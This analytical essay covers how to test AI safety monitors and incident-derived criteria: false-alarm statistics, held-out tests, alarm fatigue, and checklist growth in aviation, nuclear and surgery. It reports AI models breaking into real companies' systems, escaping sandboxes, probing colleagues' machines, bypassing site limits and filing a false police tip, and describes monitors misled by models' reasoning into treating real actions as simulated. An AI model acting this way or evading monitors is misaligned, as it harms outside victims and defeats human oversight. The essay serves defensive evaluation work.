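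Calculations for staged screening assume that the stages make mistakes independently, but often they won't. Anthropic replayed three of its incidents through a monitor that reads transcripts after the fact, with a second stage filtering what the first flags. It flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the figure rose to about 50%. Adding another stage that reads the same reasoning would reduce false alarms but probably wouldn't catch the actions this monitor missed.

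Removing the reasoning everywhere would also miss incidents. The same monitor would have caught the research model, but mainly because that model wrote down that it had harmed a real company. When the monitor saw only the model's actions, it flagged none of them. A developer could run one monitor with the reasoning and one without, and investigate if either raises an alarm. That would catch both incidents, but it would nearly double the false alarms if the two monitors' alarms seldom overlap.

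### What frequent false alarms do to people

The sums so far are based on the assumption that the person who checks an alarm is equally careful every time. There is good evidence from hospitals that this is too optimistic. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded the alarms of 461 intensive-care patients, and nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* reports that the study's monitors, on 77 beds, produced more than 2.5 million alarms of all kinds in one month. Of the six types of heart alarm that the team checked, the most accurate was right 68.7% of the time and the least accurate 3.3%.

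Staff who hear many alarms respond late, reset the limits to unsafe levels or switch the sound off, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. The paper cites US Food and Drug Administration figures that attribute 237 deaths between 2002 and 2004 to neglected alarms. This behavior is called alarm fatigue, and it seems to grow with the share of alarms that need no action. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, nurses who estimated that share at below 30% had an average fatigue score of 27.6, while those who estimated it at above 70% scored 35.4. Nurses with more years of experience were no less fatigued. The survey cannot show whether needless alarms caused the fatigue, since fatigued nurses may also be quicker to judge an alarm needless.

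Calder's staff would face fewer than two alarms a day, far fewer than a nurse does. But even the worst heart alarm in the study was right about 37 times as often as Calder's would be. Someone checking Calder's alarms would see a real one about every two years, and many people would change jobs before seeing any. If staff became so used to false alarms that they overlooked half of the real ones, the checking time per incident caught would double to about 1,100 hours, which is still a small amount of time for catching an incident. The greater danger is that they would also start overlooking other alarms that are usually right.

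Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. Its automated monitors flag training environments with flaws such as rewards for cheating, and a person then decides whether each flag is justified. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training too long. It doesn't say why, but it says the review system was under strain by the spring, when the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

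A reviewer in that job had much less reason to assume a false alarm than one at Calder. During a month-long freeze in April, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only once they were fixed. If one environment in ten is flawed, a detector as good as Calder's alarm that checks 1,000 of them would flag 90 flawed environments and four or five sound ones, so about 95% of its flags would be right. At Calder, the same detector is almost always wrong, and a reviewer cannot tell from an alert alone whether it is likely to be right.

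People may not learn from experience either. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) gave people a problem with the same numbers as the green cab problem 200 times and revealed the true state after every round. The average answer fell only from 64% to 54%, while the correct answer was 41%. In a version where people could stop looking at the results, half did so within 20 rounds. But when Esponda and colleagues added a simple table that kept a running count of the results, the average answer fell to 44%.

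A developer could print such a count on every alert. But people who saw only "412 alarms, none real" would be likely to ignore the next alarm, even though Calder's alarm would often produce a record like that when working as intended. The alert also needs to show the threshold for acting. For a run that has passed both of Calder's stages, it might say, "About 1 in 26 of these is real. Pause the run if you think the chance is above 1 in 500."

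## Testing a criterion on cases it was not written from

A criterion written after an incident will nearly always catch that incident, because the people who wrote it had the record in front of them and would have changed any draft that missed it. Failing on the original case would be a serious fault, but passing shows only that they did what they set out to do.

In the 1990s, several groups of economists built models to warn of currency crises, based on records of past crises and signs such as shrinking foreign reserves. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) tested how well three models proposed before 1997 would have helped someone in late 1996 predict the Asian crisis. Two gave no useful forecasts, and the third gave some information but was still unreliable.

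Indicators did little better with the crisis of 2008. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) tested whether more than sixty possible causes, such as rising house prices, could explain how badly the crisis hit each of 107 countries. All the causes were measured in 2006 or earlier. They could not link most of the commonly cited ones to the countries that the crisis hit. They also had the benefit of hindsight, whereas a real warning system would have had to predict the timing too.

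Frankel and Saravelos (2012) were more hopeful in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?* They chose their indicators from a review of more than eighty earlier papers, and found that a country's central bank reserves in 2007 helped predict how hard the crisis would hit it. Reserves had already proved useful across many crises, a record that an indicator drawn from a single crisis cannot have.

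An AI developer with one incident is worse off than any of these economists, but it can create its own test cases. It makes sense to start with the cases closest to the original incident, because they are the easiest to make and a criterion that fails on them doesn't need harder tests.

### Repeats of the incident

Suppose Calder, the invented developer, reruns its incident until it has 20 runs in which the agent breaks in again, and its new alarm for network scanning flags all 20. If the alarm's sensitivity on such repeats were s, the chance of this result would be s^20. That chance is about 5% when s is 86% and smaller when s is lower, so Calder can be 95% confident that the alarm's sensitivity on such repeats is above about 86%.

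| Cases flagged | With 95% confidence, sensitivity is above |
|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 19 of 20 | 78% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 1 of 1 | 5% |

The 86% applies only to repeats of this incident. The 20 runs count as one case in a sample of incidents in general, so the 5% in the last row applies. Calder could not raise that figure by rerunning the same incident, even a thousand times.

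Repeats are still worth running, because the alarm might fail on them. If it had caught the original but only 12 of the 20 repeats, Calder would know that the first catch had been lucky. The repeats should start well before the break-in, because one that starts late contains much of the original record, including whatever the alarm responded to.

OpenAI ran a test of this kind on the long-running model that had left its sandbox to post on GitHub. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reported that its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, but it gave no counts. The counts matter with a small set, because even nine catches out of ten would be compatible with a sensitivity as low as 61%.

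OpenAI cautions that the model did not always repeat the same misaligned action, partly because of randomness and partly because the rebuilt environments were imperfect. A replay doesn't test the monitor if the model behaves well, but it is a slightly broader test than an exact copy if the model misbehaves in a different way.

OpenAI rated all the missed actions as low severity. In one, the model explored other machines assigned to its user and, without good reason, tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. The low ratings may be right, since it isn't obvious that either action could have done great damage. But both actions had little effect for reasons unrelated to the monitor, and a rating based on what happened is open to the outcome bias that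 Baron and Hershey found in their students. A developer can reduce this bias by rating each miss on what would have happened if the action had worked, using a scale chosen before the replay.

OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. This is better evidence than the replay because the situations were new, but its strength depends on the number of sessions, which OpenAI didn't give. Three hundred independent sessions without a serious circumvention would put the rate below about 1%, and 3,000 would put it below 0.1%. Both figures assume that any serious circumvention would have been detected, and much of that detection probably depended on the new monitor.

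### Altered versions

The next test keeps the cause of the incident and changes the details. Calder could give the agent a different scanning tool, slow the scan down, split it between two agents, or set the agent an ordinary office task. If the alarm flags all 20 repeats but only 11 of 20 altered versions, its sensitivity on the altered versions is probably between 32% and 77%, and the alarm is overfitted to something particular about the original. Calder can also keep the details and remove the danger, for example by instructing the agent to scan the network. The alarm should then stay silent.

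Anthropic then tested for the same problem in other kinds of work. It wrote tasks in software engineering, data engineering and running computer systems that a model could not finish without probing or breaking a simulated sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in 70% of runs, and Claude Mythos 5 in 59%. But in the simulated hacking exercise, which was closer to the real incidents, Sonnet 4.6 had done severe harm in 27% of runs and Mythos 5 in 82%.

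The two tests count different acts, so 27% and 70% are not comparable, but the models' ranking changes from one test to the other. A developer that ranked them on the hacking exercise alone would have put Sonnet 4.6 among the safer models, and might have let it do ordinary coding with too little supervision.

Anthropic's tests before release had missed the problem because it had never run a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. A developer can look for such gaps by listing the conditions it varies in its tests and checking which pairs have never occurred together.

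### Other organisations' incidents

An incident at another company is usually a better held-out case than one the developer makes, because the people who wrote the criterion did not choose the conditions. If a criterion catches three separate incidents out of three, its sensitivity is above 37%. This figure is much lower than the 86% from reruns of a single incident, but it covers separate incidents.

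Some of the necessary records are public. Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis, and any developer can run its own monitors on the transcript. Developers should do this before adjusting their monitors, because the transcript is no longer a held-out case once someone tunes a monitor to it.

A developer can run a similar test on its own incidents with monitors it built earlier for another purpose. Anthropic did this with auto mode, a feature of its coding product that checks each action before the model carries it out. If auto mode refuses an action, the model can try something else. After three refusals in a row, it asks the user what to do.

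| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | What the model did after a block, in limited reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried a similar action and met another block |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real company |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely tried to continue the attack |

Anthropic concluded that auto mode would have dealt with two of the three incidents. With so few cases, that result only puts its sensitivity above about 14%. Anthropic also reports that the blocking monitors it built after the incidents catch these behaviours reliably. Auto mode's record is the more useful guide to how a monitor might do on the next surprise, because nobody had designed auto mode for these cases.

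The percentages are rates per action, so their effect over a whole incident depends on how the system responds to blocks. If blocks were independent, the chance that any given action would begin a run of three blocks would be 29% for Mythos 5 (0.66³) and about 1 in 2,900 for the research model (0.07³). If it took three blocks in a row to alert the user, they would probably hear about Mythos 5 within a few dozen actions but might never hear about the research model. If a single block were enough, even a 7% rate would give a 97% chance of an alert within 50 actions. A monitor too weak to stop an attack may still block enough actions to trigger an alert, so a developer should test the response along with the indicator.

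Alerting someone at every block would have been impractical here, because auto mode flags too much in hacking evaluations for Anthropic to use it there. Anthropic suspects the 7% is so low because the run looked unusually like a normal exercise, and auto mode is instructed to allow the intended activity of such exercises. If so, an exemption meant to prevent false alarms also hid an attack. More generally, a model's stated reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it.

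### OpenAI's claim of an earlier warning

A developer that has had an incident has a strong interest in reporting that its current monitors would have caught it. On 26 August, OpenAI claimed that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

In the same account, OpenAI wrote that during its investigation it had used hindsight to improve its monitor's recall (sensitivity) for the types of behaviour in the incident. It did not say whether this was the monitor behind the claim. If it was, OpenAI tested the monitor on the same case it had used to improve it, so success was almost certain. If the deployed monitor did not include those improvements, the result is much stronger. OpenAI could settle this by running the version it was already using elsewhere in early July, unchanged, on the same records.

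At least one other outside victim came before Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, on 9 July an agent took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. An alert "more than a day" earlier could have come before or after the Modal break-in. Axios reported that the agents also got into a user's account on another service, which OpenAI did not name. A fuller claim would give the time of the alert and compare it with the time of the first harm to anyone.

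OpenAI also did not report how many false alarms the monitor would have raised in the same weeks. An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, staff received a correct alert about the message board and let the evaluation continue. The 30-minute rule makes the same decision less likely now, but it improves how staff respond to alerts and would need its own test.

OpenAI's result for its auto-review system, which checks what its models do when customers use them, may be less affected by hindsight, because OpenAI did not describe building the system around this incident. The system would have flagged "a multitude" of dangerous actions, but that does not show what share it would have caught. Hundreds of agents were at work for days, so a system that caught one dangerous action in a hundred could still have flagged a multitude.

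### Ordinary harmless runs

The tests so far concern misses. To test for false alarms, the developer needs runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose there are 600 such runs and Calder's alarm stays silent on all of them. With a false-alarm rate of f, the chance of this is (1 − f)^600, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.5%. The false-alarm rate is therefore below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of runs gives about the same limit. One false alarm among the 600 would raise the limit to about 0.8%.

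The result still allows for up to 500 false alarms a year, which is 0.5% of Calder's 100,000 annual runs. To be confident of fewer than ten a year, Calder would need about 30,000 harmless runs without a single alarm. Harmless runs are plentiful, so this is feasible, but the runs have to be independent. If the 600 runs were 30 tasks repeated 20 times each, and the alarm always responds to a given task in the same way, Calder has only 30 independent cases, and the upper limit on its false alarm rate is 9.5%.

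Calder should sample runs at random, because people who write a criterion tend to think of harmless runs that look harmless. Calder should also keep a separate set of difficult harmless runs, such as authorised hacking exercises. For example, when Anthropic scored only the models' actions, its cyber classifiers flagged more than 40% of turns in each of three incidents, including many from before the model had reached the public internet, when it was still doing the exercise it had been given. Someone who tested the classifiers on the incidents alone would see excellent sensitivity but miss the false alarms.

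### A model known to be bad

If every model scores zero on a behaviour test, the models may be safe or the test may be unable to provoke the behaviour. A developer can tell which by also testing a model it knows to be unsafe.

Anthropic ran such a test in its simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The model had a hacking task it could not complete honestly, and it could find other agents' notes about attacking Hugging Face. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it was in an evaluation and that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count. Anthropic deliberately made the flaws easy to exploit so the test would measure willingness, not skill. None of the eight ordinary models attacked. The version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs, with an error bar from about 26% to 52%.

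Because the cheating model attacked, Anthropic knows that the simulation can produce an attack. This makes the ordinary models' zeros informative, but it doesn't show that those models would never attack. The width of the error bar suggests about 50 runs. If each ordinary model also had 50 runs, its zero is compatible with an attack rate of up to about 6%. Seven runs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack from a model that attacks as often as the cheating one. For a model that attacks once in a thousand runs, the same chance would require about 3,000 runs.

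The more serious limit is that models can be bad in different ways. Mythos 5 had attacked real systems and was the worst model in the simulated hacking exercise, yet it scored zero here, which is a pass. The simulation apparently detects whatever training on cheating produced in the Opus 4.8 version but misses whatever was wrong with Mythos 5. A developer would do better to use several models made bad in different ways. Based on the patterns OpenAI found in its own incident, one could be trained to cheat, another to persist no matter what, and a third to adopt other agents' goals.

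### A trial in which alarms trigger nothing

A silent trial can reveal problems in daily use that replaying old records can't, such as a monitor that isn't connected to every system or alerts that go to someone who has left the company. In its trial, Calder runs the new alarm on all its work for a month and records every alert, but the alarm does not pause anything.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, Calder should expect about 42 alerts from the month's 8,300 runs. If it gets 42, the rate is probably between 0.36% and 0.68%, which is precise enough for Calder to decide how many people it needs to check the alerts. Staff can also sort the alerts by cause. If 30 of the 42 come from one routine task, a small change to the criterion may remove most of the checking work.

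The same month provides almost no evidence about sensitivity, because Calder expects only 0.04 incidents in that time. To measure it, Calder would have to plant test incidents among the ordinary runs. Someone must also read the silent alerts every day and have the authority to intervene, since any of them could indicate a real incident. The older alarms stay on throughout.

OpenAI instead let the new monitor for its long-running model pause sessions from the start. It made the first version conservative, then tuned it to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions. Users could continue after a false alarm. This may well be the better choice when a model has already misbehaved and only a limited group is using it, because a needless pause inconveniences them only slightly. But each adjustment changes the criterion slightly. OpenAI wanted to reduce interruptions without weakening the safeguards,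 and checking that requires repeating the earlier tests after every change.

### Cases that nobody was looking for

Every test of sensitivity depends on a set of known incidents, and a developer knows mainly about the kinds it has searched for. Anthropic's first search, begun on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, looked for similar incidents. The later reports were broader in scope.

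| Published | What Anthropic examined | What it was looking for | What it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 141,006 hacking evaluation runs | Break-ins to real systems | Three incidents |
| 31 August | Recent internal evaluations of unreleased models | Sandbox escapes and misconfigurations | No escapes from its own sandbox tooling, but various misconfigurations that models had used |
| 9 September | About 481 million transcripts | Signs of internet access, followed by a review by Claude | The three incidents and a fourth found in August; nothing else as severe |
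| 9 October | Evaluations and internal use | Unintended actions more broadly | Four kinds of less severe action |

The October report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes models exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evading limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal real-world impact. Some involved US government websites. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) describes those cases in harsher terms.

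These cases do not contradict the September report. Anthropic had written that its wide search found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". That wording does not rule out less severe ones, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the search had found nothing else.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide through a web form, leaving the name and contact fields blank. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model as writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Submitting a web form leaves much the same signs of internet access as a break-in, so the first stage of the wide search should have flagged this run if it was among those scanned. Either the search did not cover the run, perhaps because the tip came later, or the second stage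 did not identify a problem, or Anthropic saw the tip and did not count it as comparable.

A set of incidents found by searching for break-ins can therefore measure sensitivity only to break-ins. The October cases would be a useful held-out test for any criterion that a developer wrote in August. An alarm for network scanning would presumably miss the false tip and the paid data. A criterion for acting without checking authorisation, which the reruns of the Opus 4.7 incident suggested, might catch both. Calder could find neighbouring cases by having someone read a random sample of its runs without any criterion in mind. Finding nothing in 300 runs would suggest that misconduct of any kind occurs in fewer than about 1% of all runs. A sample of that size would not help with rare disasters, but mild misconduct can be much more common.

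According to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects other people's websites, but if such cases become rarer in evaluations after October, the reason may be the lack of web access and not better models.

### How training on a test spoils it

A test uses a few dozen situations to represent the thousands a model will meet in use. If the developer trains the model on those situations, the model may lose the general tendency the test was meant to measure, or it may learn only how to behave in those few dozen. The score improves equally in both cases, so it no longer indicates how the model will behave elsewhere.

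Suppose Calder has 40 test situations and its model misbehaves in half of them. Calder trains on 30 and keeps ten sealed. After training, the model behaves well in all 30 but still misbehaves in four of the sealed ten. Most of the improvement came from learning those 30 situations. If Calder had trained on all 40, it would have seen a perfect score. Ten is a rather small sample, though. Even if the model had behaved well in all ten, its rate of misbehaviour in such situations could still be as high as 26%.

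A developer can spoil a test by using it to choose between versions of a model, even without training on it. If 20 versions all misbehave 10% of the time and each is tested on 30 runs, any one version has a 4% chance of a perfect score by luck, and there is a 58% chance that at least one will get one. If Calder picks that version and reports its score, the model will look safe even though it still misbehaves 10% of the time. Calder needs to test the chosen version again on situations that played no part in the choice.

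OpenAI's account of its long-running model describes a better approach, which is to train a general skill. OpenAI noticed that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, trained the model to remember them, and found that it stayed aligned for longer. With this approach, the tests written from the incidents remain partly independent of the training, provided that the model is not also trained on them. OpenAI did not say whether it trained the model on those tests, and it gave no figures for its claim that improving on them led to safer behaviour in real use.

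A good example of a score that training had not yet distorted comes from 12 scenarios Anthropic wrote after the incidents to measure biased reasoning. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 on them, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6 (lower is better). Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before, so it could hardly have trained those models to do well on this measure. But it had built the scenarios to bring out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other existing models. Using scenarios in which those models were known to fail may have put them at a disadvantage.

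Scores for the next generation of models will need to be interpreted more cautiously. Anthropic has sensibly made its simulations of the hacking exercise, the sandbox escape and the Hugging Face attack a standard part of pre-release testing, but staff who see a model fail will naturally change it until it passes. Anthropic is also expanding its training on deliberately impossible tasks, which resemble the test conditions. A future score of zero on these simulations would be more convincing if the people who train the models had never seen some of the scenarios.

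## How checklists grow after accidents, and how items are retired

A criterion that passes its tests will probably stay on the developer's list for years. For *Decluttering Safety* (2025), Lim, Lingard and colleagues interviewed 18 people from the Australian construction industry, where each risky job needs a written safety plan. A consultant told them that these plans start small, grow after every incident or near miss, and reach 20, 30 or even 50 pages because nobody removes anything.

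*Safety clutter*, by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, traces the study of safety clutter to Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker, who in 2018 defined it as procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but don't make the work safer. Rae and co-authors described three ways it builds up. People duplicate an existing check, extend a rule to work where the danger is absent, or specify a simple precaution in so much detail that it becomes a burden. An AI developer would be extending a rule in this way if it applied its rules for evaluations of hacking to agents that format spreadsheets.

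### Why adding is easier than removing

After an accident, people expect a visible response, and a new rule is the easiest to show. No comparable event prompts anyone to ask which old rules are no longer useful.

Keeping a check and dropping it also burden different people. Suppose a manager at Calder responds to its incident by requiring a one-minute manual check of each of its 100,000 yearly test runs. The manager spends an afternoon writing the rule, and other people spend 1,667 hours a year carrying it out, which costs about $167,000 at $100 an hour. If the check lowers the yearly chance of a $10 million incident by 1 in 1,000, it is worth only $10,000 a year, and Calder should drop it. But a manager who drops it gets little credit for the saving and is answerable for the decision if an incident follows. A regulator told Lim and colleagues that companies keep old procedures because they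 fear being held to account if they change one and something goes wrong.

People may also not think of removing things. In eight experiments, *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021) found that people trying to improve something tended to look for things to add, especially when they had a lot on their minds or nothing reminded them that they could subtract. FORRT's entry on the paper, in a database of repeated studies, records one successful replication, in which participants produced 1,155 ideas for adding something and 297 for taking something away. A reminder is a simple remedy, so a form for proposing a new indicator could ask which existing one it might replace.

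Raheemy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established a direct link between clutter and serious injuries. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) summarises their work, for which they held discussions with 29 safety professionals and spent about 200 hours observing 11 building sites. One participant spent more than 90 minutes every morning on overlapping forms before work could start, which left less time for watching dangerous work.

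Asking staff what to remove isn't enough either. In *Identifying Safety Practices Perceived as Low Value*, Halligan, Janes and colleagues asked 1,041 health workers in Britain and Australia to complete the sentence "It is a waste of time doing 'X'". They named paperwork most often, and some thought its purpose was to protect their employer from legal trouble. But British staff also named incident reporting 25 times, and some named double-checking medicines. The question's wording invites complaints, and a nurse whose double-checks have never found an error cannot tell from that experience whether they are worthless.

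### Shoes at the airport

In December 2001, Richard Reid tried to detonate explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami. Other passengers stopped him, and the plane landed safely. According to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025), the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) introduced its shoes-off policy in 2006, citing "a continuing threat".

The attempt showed that airport screening in 2001 could miss explosives in a shoe, but it gave almost no information about how many other people would try the same thing. The rule still applied to all passengers aged 12 to 75, according to Value the Markets' *Travelers no longer have to remove their shoes during security screenings*. If 600 million passengers a year each lost 20 seconds, they lost 3.3 million hours in total, and the agency did not pay for that time.

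The shoe-removal rule ended on 8 July 2025. Ali (2025), in *Homeland Security ends mandatory shoe removal at airport screening*, reported that the government had first evaluated the equipment at each airport and run a pilot programme. The agency had already let members of its PreCheck scheme keep their shoes on, and officers can still ask individuals to remove them. This was a careful way to retire a rule, although it took 19 years. Officials argued that newer technology and other layers of security had made shoe removal unnecessary, which leaves open whether it was worthwhile before.

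### The 1,500-hour rule

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The following year Congress required airline co-pilots to hold the same certificate as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Airlines had until August 2013 to comply. Regional airlines had commonly hired pilots with as few as 250 hours, according to *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (Perkinson, 2026).

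Both Colgan pilots would have met the new minimum for flight hours. *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents* (Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues) gives the captain's total as 3,379 hours and the first officer's as 2,244, but the captain had only 111 hours on that type of aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the captain had responded wrongly to a warning that the plane was about to stall. It also blamed poor monitoring of airspeed and the airline's inadequate procedures. The FAA's *Colgan Findings* (2022) also lists the captain's long-standing weakness in instrument flying and the airline's failure to deal with fatigue among pilots who commuted long distances. The crash therefore showed faults in training, procedures and rest, whereas the best-known part of the law set a minimum for total flight hours.

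The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated the costs and benefits in FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013).

| Part of the change | Cost over 20 years | Safety benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for first officers, nearly all of it the cost of the hours | $6.4 billion, before $2.3 billion in savings from credit for military and academic training and a lower minimum age | "No Identifiable Accident Benefits" |
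| New training course and qualification on the aircraft type | $313 million | $577 million |

The training covered stalls, icing and other problems that investigators had found in accidents. Critics of the hours requirement noted that only seven of the 31 airline accidents in the FAA's analysis involved a first officer with fewer than 1,500 hours. The FAA replied that in the three accidents where it rated the new rules most effective, neither pilot had the experience the rules would require for the job. Its analysts thought more experience would have made a difference in those three cases.

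Boss and colleagues examined 50 major accidents between 1991 and 2010. Only two of the first officers (4%) had fewer than 1,500 flight hours, and investigators did not blame the pilots' performance for either accident. To judge whether the 4% figure counts against the rule, we also need to know what share of all flights had such first officers. The figure would be reassuring if they had been on 17% of flights, their share in a cockpit study described by the Flight Safety Foundation, but worrying if they had been on 1%.

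Supporters of the hours requirement point to the safety record. Perkinson, writing for the pilots' union that campaigned for the rule, counts nearly 1,100 deaths in US airline accidents in the 20 years before it and a 99.8% fall in the fatality rate between 2010 and 2024. But that period begins three years before the rule took effect and ends just before two accidents in 2025. The same law brought in better training, limits on duty time and better records of pilots' histories, so we cannot tell from the fall which measure worked. The Air Current, an aviation publication, found little evidence linking hours to accidents but suggested that the rule may have helped indirectly, by making pilots better able to resist commercial pressure.

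This evidence supports the new training much more strongly than the hours requirement. Removing the requirement would still be difficult, because whoever did it would be blamed for the next crash involving a less experienced first officer. In 2022 the FAA refused to let Republic Airways hire graduates of the airline's own academy with 750 hours. Bryan Bedford, who used to run Republic and now heads the FAA, told senators in December 2025 that the rule should stay, alongside structured training.

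### After Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators thought it had closed and the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake when a valve stuck there but caught it in about 20 minutes, and no one had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

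The accident at Three Mile Island exposed a misleading instrument, poor training and a failure to pass on news of a near miss. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's action plan of 1980 went much further, covering emergency planning, staffing, control-room design and many other subjects. Some items followed directly from the accident, such as a direct indication of whether relief valves were open. Others were harder to connect to a reduction in risk. For example, plants had to be able to take and analyse samples of reactor coolant within three hours of deciding to do so, because staff at Three Mile Island had struggled to get a sample. About 20 years later the commission began letting plants drop the special sampling systems, after accepting that operators would rely on other instruments in an emergency. In 2003 it also dropped a requirement, extended after the accident, for equipment that slowly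 removes hydrogen. The equipment would have done little in the most dangerous accidents, which produce hydrogen much faster than it could remove it.

As early as 1981, senior managers at the commission interviewed utilities and warned that the pace of new requirements might itself have become a safety problem. American reactors became more reliable over the next two decades. But the requirements arrived together, and at the same time the industry set up its own institute to inspect plants and share lessons so, as with the pilots, nobody can accurately tell how much each change helped.

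### When a checklist works

Surgery, however, provides evidence that checklists can save lives. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a 19-item list in eight hospitals around the world (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). The surgical team goes through the list aloud at three points in an operation, confirming details such as the patient's identity and the site of the incision.

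Results from later studies of surgical checklists varied. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared over 200,000 operations before and after the province-wide adoption of checklists. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported a trial in two Norwegian hospitals that introduced the list to one surgical specialty after another in random order.

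| Study | Deaths without and with the list | Complications without and with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, 8 hospitals | 1.5% and 0.8% | 11.0% and 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, 101 hospitals | 0.71% and 0.65% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Haugen and colleagues, 2 hospitals | 1.6% and 1.0% | 19.9% and 11.5% |

The first study had no comparison group, so other improvements may explain some of the effect it found. The Norwegian trial is stronger evidence on complications, though its difference in deaths could be due to chance. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a fall of a fifth in deaths to a slight rise, but not with the halving found in the first study.

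How staff used the list probably explains part of the disagreement. Ontario's hospitals reported that nearly all their teams were using it, but a ticked form doesn't prove that anyone stopped to talk. In a Dutch hospital, van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012) found that patients' odds of death were less than half what they had been before the list was introduced if staff completed all of it, and no lower if staff completed only part. That comparison overstates the list's benefit, because staff are more likely to skip items in emergencies, when patients are already in more danger. Still, a short list seems to work better when it makes people talk to each other at a fixed moment than when they treat it as paperwork. An AI developer should therefore check what people do with each indicator before deciding that the indicator is useless.

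### Keeping a list short

The nuclear commission limits new requirements mainly through its backfit rule, which it rewrote in 1985 and again in 1988 after a court struck down the 1985 version. Before imposing a new requirement on an existing plant, the commission must normally show that the requirement would substantially increase overall protection and that this gain justifies the direct and indirect costs. The test does not apply to measures needed for adequate protection of the public or for compliance with existing rules. After the Fukushima disaster, the commission used the adequate-protection exception to order plants to prepare portable emergency equipment.

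A developer could adopt the same test, but it has two weaknesses. It controls what is added to the list but doesn't remove anything, and an estimate of a new item's benefit can leave out its effect on existing items. At Calder, a second alarm for the kind of incident that the scanning alarm detects would raise the number caught each year from 0.45 to 0.495. That increase is worth about $450,000, and checking the second alarm's false alarms would cost only $25,000. But if twice as many alarms led staff to overlook one real alert in ten, the two alarms together would catch 0.446 incidents a year, slightly fewer than the first alarm caught alone.

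A fixed limit on alerts addresses this. If Calder decides that its staff can check 600 alerts a year properly, anyone who wants to add an alarm that produces 500 has to make another one more precise or retire it. Calder should then rank alarms by what each one catches that the others miss, because two alarms that catch the same incidents can both look excellent when judged separately. The limit needs an exception for alarms about catastrophes, which would rank low because they rarely catch anything.

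Merging items can save work without reducing protection. A contractor told Lim and colleagues that the company repeated its rules for working at height across many documents, so one change could require 20 updates. Staff would miss one or two, and workers would then get conflicting instructions. A developer that writes the same limit on internet access into six test procedures runs the same risk.

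If a checklist item has no expiry date, somebody has to argue for removing it and take the blame if the removal goes wrong. An expiry date shifts the burden of proof to those who want to keep the item, because it lapses unless somebody argues for it. A useful safeguard could lapse because its owner was busy, so an approaching expiry date should trigger a review, and the item should stay in force until the review is finished.

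Reviewers also need to know why the item exists. Lim and colleagues heard of a company that fitted its vehicles with live tracking but still made drivers fill in a journey form, because nobody asked whether the form still added anything. A written record of the form's purpose would have prompted the question. Calder's record might look like this.

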